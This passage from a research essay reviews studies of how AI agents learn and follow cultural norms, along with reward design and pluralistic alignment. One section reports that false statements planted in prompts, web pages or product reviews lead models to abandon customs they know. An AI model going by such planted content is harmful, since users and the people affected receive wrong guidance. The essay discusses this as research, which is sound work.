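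*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on newer models. It gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro a first-person view of a simulated scene and an ordinary goal, such as reaching the other side of a road. The models could reach the goal whether they followed or broke a norm, such as using the crosswalk, and the instructions did not mention the norm. Across 1,650 trials, the models' plans reached the goal 67% of the time and followed the norm 25% of the time. Naming a broad category, such as traffic rules, raised compliance to 44%, and stating the norm raised it to 64%.

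The models mostly failed to detect that a norm applied. When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a written description of the relevant objects and people, without stating any norm, its compliance rose from 22% to 67%. Giving it five general norms from a large collection raised compliance only to 25%. Giving an agent an etiquette guide may therefore do little to improve its behavior.

For two kinds of task, returning shared objects and washing used dishes, no plan complied without a hint. A reward for completion alone would teach agents to stop once they had done what the instruction asked, which could explain this result, but the study does not test that explanation.

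*NormAct* doesn't compare cultures, and the researchers say its norms are not culturally universal. One of its eleven tasks requires giving priority to an elder, and another requires waiting in a queue. These norms can conflict, as in the example of the old man in the post office. An agent trained to score well on both tasks would still need to learn which norm takes precedence in a given country.

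### Learning a custom from a conversation

Wu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *SocialCC*, argued that tests of cultural knowledge don't measure the ability to apply it in an interaction, and built a benchmark of conversations to measure that ability. People usually learn customs by watching others and making mistakes, and Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, tested whether models also improve with experience.

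They wrote 1,264 scenarios set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. In each one, a learner wants something from a character played by a larger model, Gemma 4 31B. The character grants it only if the learner follows the relevant, unstated norms. A conversation lasts at most four turns. Gemma 4 31B then judges the learner's conduct against the correct norms and gives the learner a reputation score of 1, 0 or −1. The average score is the share of conversations in which the learner complied minus the share in which it broke a norm.

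The learners were small models with up to 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues compared their ordinary behaviour with their behaviour under three changes. The first prompted the learner to reason about the situation and its norms at every turn. The second had it keep notes at every turn on the other character's beliefs and desires. The third had it use the transcript and reputation score after each conversation to write down general norms, such as presenting business cards with both hands.

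| Average reputation score | Unchanged | Reasoning | Notes at every turn | Notes after each conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.17 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.03 |

Notes written after the conversation helped every model, while reasoning gave uneven results. But the scores for notes come from the learner's second and third attempts at a scenario, when it could look up its earlier notes on it. In new scenarios, the notes raised Gemma's score by 0.12 and Qwen's by 0.06, so only part of the improvement carried over.

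Even in the best result, the agents broke many norms. Larger models in the same family generally behaved better, though their notes were mostly no closer to the true norms. Liu and colleagues conclude that the smaller models could infer norms but had trouble acting on them. The researchers measured closeness roughly, by comparing numerical representations of the notes and the true norms.

Every model did best in the New Zealand setting, and scores were lowest in China and Japan. This is consistent with a bias toward Western norms, but there was no human comparison, and a casual, friendly chatbot may just happen to satisfy New Zealand's norms.

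The reputation score resembles a language-model reward, since a judge scores the learner's conduct and the learner changes in response. However, the learner only changes its notes, without any training. The judge is also given the correct norm, so the experiment shows what an agent can learn from an informed judge. It does not test what an agent would learn from a judge with narrow assumptions.

### Communities with invented rules

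*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on invented, arbitrary rules, such as a zigzag queue or a ban on using one of the doors, because a model may already have read about real customs such as Japanese business card etiquette. The agent arrives as a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or post office and spends 200 steps among characters who follow the rule most of the time. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a red cross. The agent must then complete new tasks without breaking it.

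Claude Opus 5 managed this in 55% of trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44%. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91% when told the rule, so following the rule was much easier than discovering it. The best human performance on each rule averaged 88%, but this overstates typical human performance because it leaves out everyone who did worse.

The models learned mainly from their own violations. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that nobody could go near members of another group, and it kept this rule while other characters went near them 173 times without a penalty. It revised the rule only after being penalized itself. Human participants said they relied on watching others, or equally on that and their own violations. Outside the test, an agent that learns mainly from its own violations would have to offend people before learning what offends them, and most people don't signal offence as clearly as the red cross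 used in the test.

Training helped a little. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a small Qwen model to choose permitted actions and judge other characters' actions. Its success rate on rules it had not seen in training rose from 0% to 14%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

### When a page contradicts what the model has learned

An agent may drop a custom it has learned when a web page contradicts it. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) studied this with CultureLens, a set of 9,261 situations in 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the documented custom is to open it later. The study measures written advice rather than actions, but it is directly relevant to agents that read web pages before they act.

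The researchers tested three open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. When told the country, the models picked the customary behaviour from two options 76% to 87% of the time, but the advice they wrote themselves matched the custom only 58% to 75% of the time. With no country in the prompt, their advice matched the customs of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other countries, consistent with Eriksson and colleagues' findings on default judgments of manners. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports many cases of models recognising a taboo but then failing to act safely.

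Adding a false sentence, such as "Gifts are opened immediately upon receiving", had a much larger effect. The share of advice that matched the real custom fell to 18% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 43% for Qwen. Arif and colleagues then blocked the model's internal connections to the false sentence while it answered. This restored the right answer in 86% to 89% of the cases where Llama and Gemma had answered correctly when told only the country. The models had therefore kept the information about the custom even when they followed the false sentence.

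The models' responses depended more on how a norm was presented than on whether it was true. When the prompt attributed the false norm to a guide to local customs, all three models resisted it less than 8% of the time. When the user expressed doubt about it, Qwen resisted it 91% of the time. This suggests that the misleading forum comments in CASA are a realistic danger, since a shopping agent reads product descriptions and reviews by people who want to sell things.

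Training on examples that correct false norms raised the rate at which models resisted false norms to between 85% and 93%, and it also worked for countries left out of the training. But the trained models followed true norms somewhat less often, and they could dismiss a person's accurate description of a custom in that person's own community.

Obedience to stated norms is useful when the person stating them has the right to do so. *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of household robots, reversed the relevant house rules in 57 runs where the models had succeeded, and they succeeded again in 56. A family with unusual customs could therefore probably tell such a robot what they are. The difficulty is training an agent to accept a rule from the family but question the same rule from a clock seller.

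### Robots that pass people and cars that cross borders

Personal distance is an obvious test of culture for a robot, and some robots now use language models that also process images to help them keep it. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a conventional program proposes several collision-free paths, and a fine-tuned model picks the most socially acceptable one. In four kinds of encounter, the robot spent less time in people's personal space than the alternatives did, and never intruded on a social zone, such as the space between people who are interacting. The encounters differ in situation but not in country, so the result doesn't show whether people in different societies would find the distance comfortable.

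An earlier system, *VLM-Social-Nav* (2024), states its norm explicitly in the prompt, which tells the model to move to the right when passing a person. The paper notes that a designer could change this to the left for countries where people walk on the left.

*Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (2024) gives the language model a larger role, using it to adapt an existing driving policy to local traffic rules and customs without further training. For example, drivers may turn right at a red light in San Francisco but not in New York. Because such rules are written down, a language model can supply them more easily than unwritten habits about who gives way on a crowded street. In all three systems, the language model guides the vehicle or robot while it moves and does not supply a reward for training it.

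People may also hold machines to different standards, so a robot that perfectly copied a local clerk could still seem rude. In *Cultural Compass*, Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) distinguish norms between people from norms that people expect an AI to follow, and point out that people may want more deference from a machine than from another person.

### From the reward to the parcel

The clock example, with invented numbers, can show how training would pass a wrong norm to an agent. A designer trains a shopping agent with a reward of 1 for a completed purchase, plus a judge's score from 0 to 1 for how thoughtful the gift is. The judge's prompt doesn't mention culture.

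During training, a user asks for a present for a friend in Shanghai who has just had a baby. In some attempts the agent buys a handsome nursery clock, and in others a cotton blanket. A judge that overlooks the custom gives the clock 0.8 and the blanket 0.7. A judge that notices it gives the clock 0.1. If the judge notices with probability $q$, the clock's average score is

$$0.8(1-q)+0.1q=0.8-0.7q$$

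This falls below 0.7 once $q$ exceeds 1/7, or about 14%. So even a fairly inattentive judge could teach the agent to buy the blanket, because breaking the custom lowers the reward much more than a slightly duller present does.

In CASA, GPT-4o, acting as a plain assistant, pointed out the norm in 18% of shopping requests, which is above this threshold. But that rate is an average, and a judge probably catches well-known customs, such as the one about the clock, in most attempts and misses obscure ones in nearly all of them. For the customs it misses, training pushes the agent towards the wrong present every time.

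The agent also has to learn that the destination matters. Suppose that 5% of requests involve China, the judge always notices the custom there, and the clock leads by 0.1 everywhere else. An agent that buys the same present for everyone does better with the clock, by

$$0.95\times 0.1-0.05\times 0.6=0.065$$

A capable agent would probably learn to treat gifts sent to Shanghai differently, but it would have little chance to if the training requests rarely included the destination.

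| Step | How the wrong norm gets in | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The designer writes the judge's prompt | "Thoughtful" names no society | A colleague who asks where the presents will go |
| The judge scores the purchases | The clock gets the higher score | Someone familiar with Chinese customs who reads the scored records |
| The agent shops | It picks the clock, perhaps helped by a review calling it ideal for new parents | The agent, if it has learned to check for customs |
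| The user approves the order | The user has never heard of the custom | A user who has |
| The friend opens the parcel | The harm is done | The friend, who may politely say thank you |

The designer's usual measurements would show no problem, because the purchase went through and the judge's score was high. A rating from the user wouldn't help much if the user gives it before the parcel arrives. The friend is most likely to recognise the mistake but has no way to affect the reward.

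Text records can also hide the problem. In one case from *Multimodal Cultural Safety* (2025), a user asks whether to buy a Moroccan friend the most expensive shoes in a picture, and the answer warns against materials derived from pigs. A judge that saw only the product's name and price could not give that warning.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained an agent on a language-model reward and then tested its actions in several cultures. Existing work covers parts of this:

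| Work | Trained on a language-model reward? | Acts in an environment? | Compares cultures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, and the bargaining agents trained with GPT-3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| CRISP's policies | Yes | No, writes single answers | Yes |
| The helping game from the University of Washington | No, learned from people's choices | Yes | Yes |
| Qiu and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | No, a judge's score shapes the agent's notes | In conversation | Yes |
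| Li and colleagues | No, learned from known rules | Yes | Only invented communities |

*CulSTAR* (2026) may come closest. It uses reinforcement learning to train a cultural assistant that can answer, ask a clarifying question or call a tool, such as one that searches for taboos. The assistant chooses among these actions over several turns, but they all lead to a written reply, and it does not buy anything or move among people.

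A model's written answers may not predict how it behaves as an agent. In CASA, GPT-4o's awareness of norms fell sharply when it acted as an agent, and nobody has measured whether training on a culturally informed reward would prevent such a drop.

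## Arguments about which humans "human-like" should refer to

Training an agent on a language-model reward and testing it in several societies would show what it had learned, but someone would still have to decide what it should learn. Designers often describe the aim as "human-like" behaviour, which can mean that the agent acts as people do, acts in ways people approve of, or is less likely to harm anyone.

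### Resemblance, approval and safety

All three claims can be true in one society and false in another. An agent that refuses low offers in the ultimatum game acts like many students in industrial societies but unlike the Machiguenga. A robot that pats a crying child on the head might please parents in Ohio but offend many in Thailand.

Safety depends on laws and other facts as well as on opinions. For example, an assistant booking a hotel room might mention that the guest is travelling with his husband. This is harmless in Amsterdam, but it could get him arrested in some of the 67 countries that, according to a count cited in *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026), criminalise consensual same-sex activity.

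Within a single society, what people commonly do can also differ from what they want. Kazeev and Phan cite a survey in which 54% of people in Lebanon had used personal connections to get public services. An agent that did this for its user would resemble most of the people around it. Many of them may still wish that services didn't work that way, and anyone without connections would wait longer.

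A human-like manner also does not guarantee approval. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) made a chatbot seem more human and measured how people in several countries responded. Users in every country attributed more human traits to it, but trust and engagement rose only in some, and a design that raised them in one country could lower them in another. The experiment changed the chatbot's design rather than the norms it followed, so it is only indirect evidence about conduct.

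### The "which humans?" objection

Atari and colleagues object that researchers who say a model behaves like "humans" rarely say which humans, and that the unnamed population is probably WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). Almost half of the world's people had no Internet access in 2023, so they wrote little of the text that models learn from. Removing harmful content afterwards doesn't correct this imbalance, because societies differ on what is offensive and somebody has to choose whose feedback to use.

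Besides comparing opinions, they gave GPT sets of three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and asked which two were most closely related. Hair and beard belong to the same category, while shampoo is used on hair. People in WEIRD societies are more likely to pair by category. Among 31 populations, GPT's answers were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. A reward model with the same tendency might group the parts of a situation differently from the people in it, even before any question of values arose.

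*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found a similar lean in the advice of newer models. It compared three frontier models' responses to personal dilemmas, 840 in total across ten countries, with the World Values Survey. On average, the advice was more individualist than local people's values, and the gap was largest in Nigeria. In Japan, however, the advice was more traditional than people's current survey answers. The study attributes this to stereotypes about Japanese culture.

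The Japanese result supports a common reply to Atari and colleagues that "Western" is too simple a description. The models' default judgments of manners match their portrayal of the United States better than they match surveyed Americans, and on some dimensions GPT resembles no nation. Wang grouped 16 languages by how each one shifted the models' political passages, then compared the groups with a well-known map of civilisations, such as Western, Islamic and Hindu. The median agreement over 330 versions of the analysis was 0.03, on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

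This reply corrects the label but doesn't answer most of the objection. A default that matches nobody exactly can still be much closer to some people than to others, and the model's slight errors about Americans don't make its larger errors about Ethiopians less serious. The reply does change the remedy, because a designer who thought that models were simply too Western might push all non-Western answers towards family and tradition, which would make the advice for Japan worse.

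### Shared prohibitions

Someone could accept all of this and still prefer a culturally narrow reward to none. A post office robot rewarded only for stamps loses no reward by driving over a customer's papers, which even a narrow reward would penalise. On this view, societies share the most important prohibitions and differ mainly on etiquette, where mistakes do little harm. The everyday-norms survey partly supports this view. By the earlier estimate, Gemini 3.1 Pro orders about 79% of pairs of acts as people in African societies do, compared with 50% for guessing.

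Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for shared morals in ethnographies of 60 societies worldwide. They searched for passages that judged any of seven behaviours: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. The judgment was favourable in 961 of 962 observations. The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific island people who, according to an ethnographer, admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not intimidated.

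This is strong evidence against the idea that morality varies without limit, but the categories are broad. "Helping family" includes giving relatives preferential treatment and avenging their deaths. The entry on theft adds "from your group at least", so a society that allowed stealing from outsiders could still count as respecting property. Fair division of disputed resources, which matters a lot for bargaining agents, appeared in only nine societies, though the ethnographers may not have recorded it elsewhere. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* also criticises the underlying theory for neglecting disgust and purity.

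The seven values can conflict, too. Curry and colleagues found 18 other examples of conflict, half of them between family and group. An official who gives a job to a cousin, for instance, helps family but harms the group. People everywhere approve of both values, but that doesn't settle which should come first, and a reward has to rank them.

Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, tested prohibitions more directly. They read seven short stories to 237 adults in five small-scale societies in South America and the Pacific region, in a Ukrainian village and in urban California. In each story a man did something seriously wrong, such as stealing from a stranger, committing rape or beating his wife without provocation. On average, 95.2% of participants called the act bad or extremely bad.

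But people in all seven societies condemned the acts less if they had happened long ago or far away. In four of the societies, people also condemned the acts less if a local authority called them "not bad". An agent that resembled people in these ways would be less safe. It might treat cheating a stranger abroad as a minor offence, or treat cheating anyone as acceptable once an authority had approved it.

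The words "without provocation" may matter as well. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, report World Values Survey answers on whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. In New Zealand 91% said never, but in Tajikistan only 23% did, and most people chose something in between. The two studies covered different societies, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people can share a prohibition and disagree about its exceptions. They may also disagree about excuses. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* describes how American and European law distinguishes accidents from deliberate harm, and examines whether people everywhere give intentions so much weight.

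In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) also found both shared and varying judgments, using 70,000 responses to dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several. The general pattern of which sacrifices people found more acceptable was universal, but its strength varied substantially between countries, so people in two countries can share the pattern and still disagree about a particular sacrifice.

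A narrow prior is better than no social reward at all, because it would discourage many acts that people nearly everywhere condemn. But that is a weak reason to leave the prior narrow. Designers can also recruit local raters or write explicit rules, and some of the disagreement over norms concerns exceptions to serious prohibitions, where mistakes can do real harm.

### Do less WEIRD models violate more rights?

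Making a model less WEIRD could make it less safe if WEIRD values fit human rights better than other values do. Zhou and colleagues tested this by having five models, all now old, answer questions from the World Values Survey. They then measured whether each model's answers were more similar to those of countries that scored higher on each part of WEIRD. Three judge models (GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM) decided by majority vote whether each answer violated an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters.

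The table's first column is a rank correlation, where a higher number means a stronger lean towards Western countries. The other columns give the percentage of answers that the judges counted as violations.

| | Western lean | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
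| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, such as BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. Both models fit that range only when compared with GPT-4, and only under two of the four documents. Qwen's rate was higher than GPT-4's by 2.1 percentage points under the Universal Declaration and 2.5 under the African charter, and BLOOM's was higher by 3.7 and 2.1. GPT-3.5 leaned West the most, yet its rates under these two documents were almost the same as Qwen's, and BLOOM had a lower rate than GPT-3.5 under all three regional charters. The gaps are also small in absolute terms. The rounding of the published percentages suggests about 350 answers per model, so the gaps under the Universal Declaration amount to roughly 7 answers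 for Qwen and 13 for BLOOM. GPT-4 was probably also the most capable of the five models, and its capability, rather than WEIRD values, could explain its low rate.

Some of the violations are doubtful. One question asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in the country's elections. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation, although the answer only describes a violation and doesn't endorse it. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the danger of less WEIRD models with the statement that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is, but both GPT-3.5 and BLOOM agreed with it. In a check of 150 answers, the judges matched the human labels 91% of the time, and a 9% error rate is large compared with differences of 2 to 4 points.

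The study is thus weak evidence that less WEIRD models are more harmful, and it measured survey answers rather than rewards or agents. It is better evidence that particular local norms conflict with rights, because in its examples, people in less WEIRD countries were more likely to choose the answers the judges flagged.

### Objections to following local norms

A designer who wants to localise a reward, meaning to fit it to the place where the agent works, first has to decide what the local norm is. Using the national average can be badly misleading, as an example in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows. The example is easily adapted to the post office. Suppose half the country's people prefer the robot to keep to the queue with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. A robot that mixes up the groups keeps to the queue 20% of the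 time for the first group and 80% for the second, but its overall rate still matches the national average of 50%.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, found that preferences varied a lot within each country it studied. The 21 models it tested mostly gave secular, self-expressive answers in every language except Hindi, where some gave more traditional answers.

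A norm can also be common and unjust. Kazeev and Phan cite UNICEF's estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary. In a country where most adults think so, an agent that earned reward for agreeing with them would learn to advise parents to hit their children. Such norms usually harm members of the same society, some of whom reject them. In Tajikistan, 23% said that wife-beating is never justified, so an agent that follows "the local norm" there takes a side in a local disagreement.

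Kazeev and Phan propose a minimum standard that no local preference can override, under which the agent should aim at competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Beyond that, it should adapt to local language and conventions, and to reasonable differences over matters such as family obligations, but it would refuse to help with a bribe even where bribes are normal. They grant that their defence of the standard comes from a particular tradition, but reply that each part depends on something other than opinion. For example, accuracy depends on the facts, and honesty on what the model itself represents as true.

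This is fairly convincing for accuracy and honesty, but the floor doesn't exclude everything they want it to. Physical punishment at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, and someone can recommend it honestly. Kazeev and Phan say safety limits on lawful but harmful outputs would remain, which suggests the four principles are not enough. Ruling out domestic violence or caste segregation seems to require a principle about harm or equality, and societies disagree about how to apply such principles. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) is more direct. It accepts many genuine values, some of them local, but rejects relativism and uses a moral threshold to exclude unacceptable options. Someone still has to set the threshold, but people can see it and argue about it.

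Even a harmless norm may not be the user's own. Naming a country in a prompt can move a model's answers towards what people there think, or towards what others say about them. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) points out that these two shifts look the same in the model's answers. The traditional advice for Japan seems to reflect what others say. Guessing a user's norms from their language is no more reliable. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, prompts in the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, and made no difference to GPT-5.4's. The safest method is to ask the user, as Kazeev and Phan recommend, though users would tire of an agent that asked about everything.

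### Forms of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to represent disagreement instead of averaging it away. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the "Overton window" of publicly acceptable views, presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model faithfully follows a stated perspective. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. They also propose tests that score a response separately for each member of a jury and combine the scores by an explicit rule.

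| Form | What the reward would have to measure | Difficulty for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Whether a response covers the reasonable views and omits the others | It can suggest three presents but has to send one |
| Steerable | How well an act fits a stated perspective | Someone has to state or guess the perspective |
| Distributional | How often each act occurs, compared with a population | Scoring one act at a time can't show this |
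| Jury | Each juror's score, and a rule for combining them | The jurors' scores have to be comparable |

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a single small model to give several perspectives in one answer. An agent could similarly list the options before acting and let the user choose. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) objects that covering many views is not enough, because people need to see the disagreement in the conversation. To account for this, a reward would have to score whole exchanges.

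Steerable pluralism is closest to the culture-specific rewards that researchers have already trained. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) recommends implementing it with personalised reward models, which can adapt to a user or group from little context. Unless users describe their own preferences, this approach can stereotype them, as any other guess about culture can.

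Ordinary training seems to work against distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between models' and people's answers to opinion questions before and after tuning, where 0 means the two distributions are identical. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance to Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 after tuning, and the distance to Japanese people's answers rose from 0.40 to 0.55.

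Matching a population is useful for simulating opinion but less so for serving people. If 60% of customers want the robot to keep to the queue, a robot that does so at random 60% of the time gives a customer what they want with probability

$$0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$$

Always keeping to the queue would satisfy 60%. The random robot's advantage is that the minority sometimes gets its way.

A jury makes the treatment of minorities an explicit choice. If $n$ jurors give an act the positive scores $s_1$ to $s_n$, one family of rules that Sorensen and colleagues suggest amounts to

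$$W_p=\left(\frac{s_1^{p}+s_2^{p}+\dots+s_n^{p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

where $p$ is at most 1 and not 0. When $p$ is 1 this is the plain average, and as $p$ falls further below zero, the result approaches the lowest score. Suppose four jurors give 9 to keeping to the queue and 5 to serving the old man first, while a fifth gives 1 and 5. With $p=1$ the queue wins by 7.4 to 5. With $p=-1$ the old man goes first, by 5 to about 3.5.

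However, comparisons fix only the gaps between a juror's scores. A reward model could equally give the fifth juror's scores as 5 and 9, and with $p=-1$ the queue would then win by about 7.8 to 5.5. Ordinary preference data doesn't put the jurors on a common scale, so designers would need another way to do it.

Some philosophers doubt that even one person's values can be measured on a common scale. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so any weights a reward gives them are arbitrary. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) also notes that training methods often require converting values to a common scale through scores or preferences. Someone must still choose whom an agent serves first, but the objection is a good reason not to treat the highest score as a measurement of what is right.

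Wu and Bodhwani add that anyone claiming pluralism has to say whose views define success. Of the 29 works in their survey that specified both a form of pluralism and a human population, none tested Overton pluralism for particular countries or subgroups. Deciding whose views count is harder for agents because, as *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) points out, they often represent several parties at once. At the post office counter, a reward steered to the old man's wishes would leave out the people waiting ahead of him.
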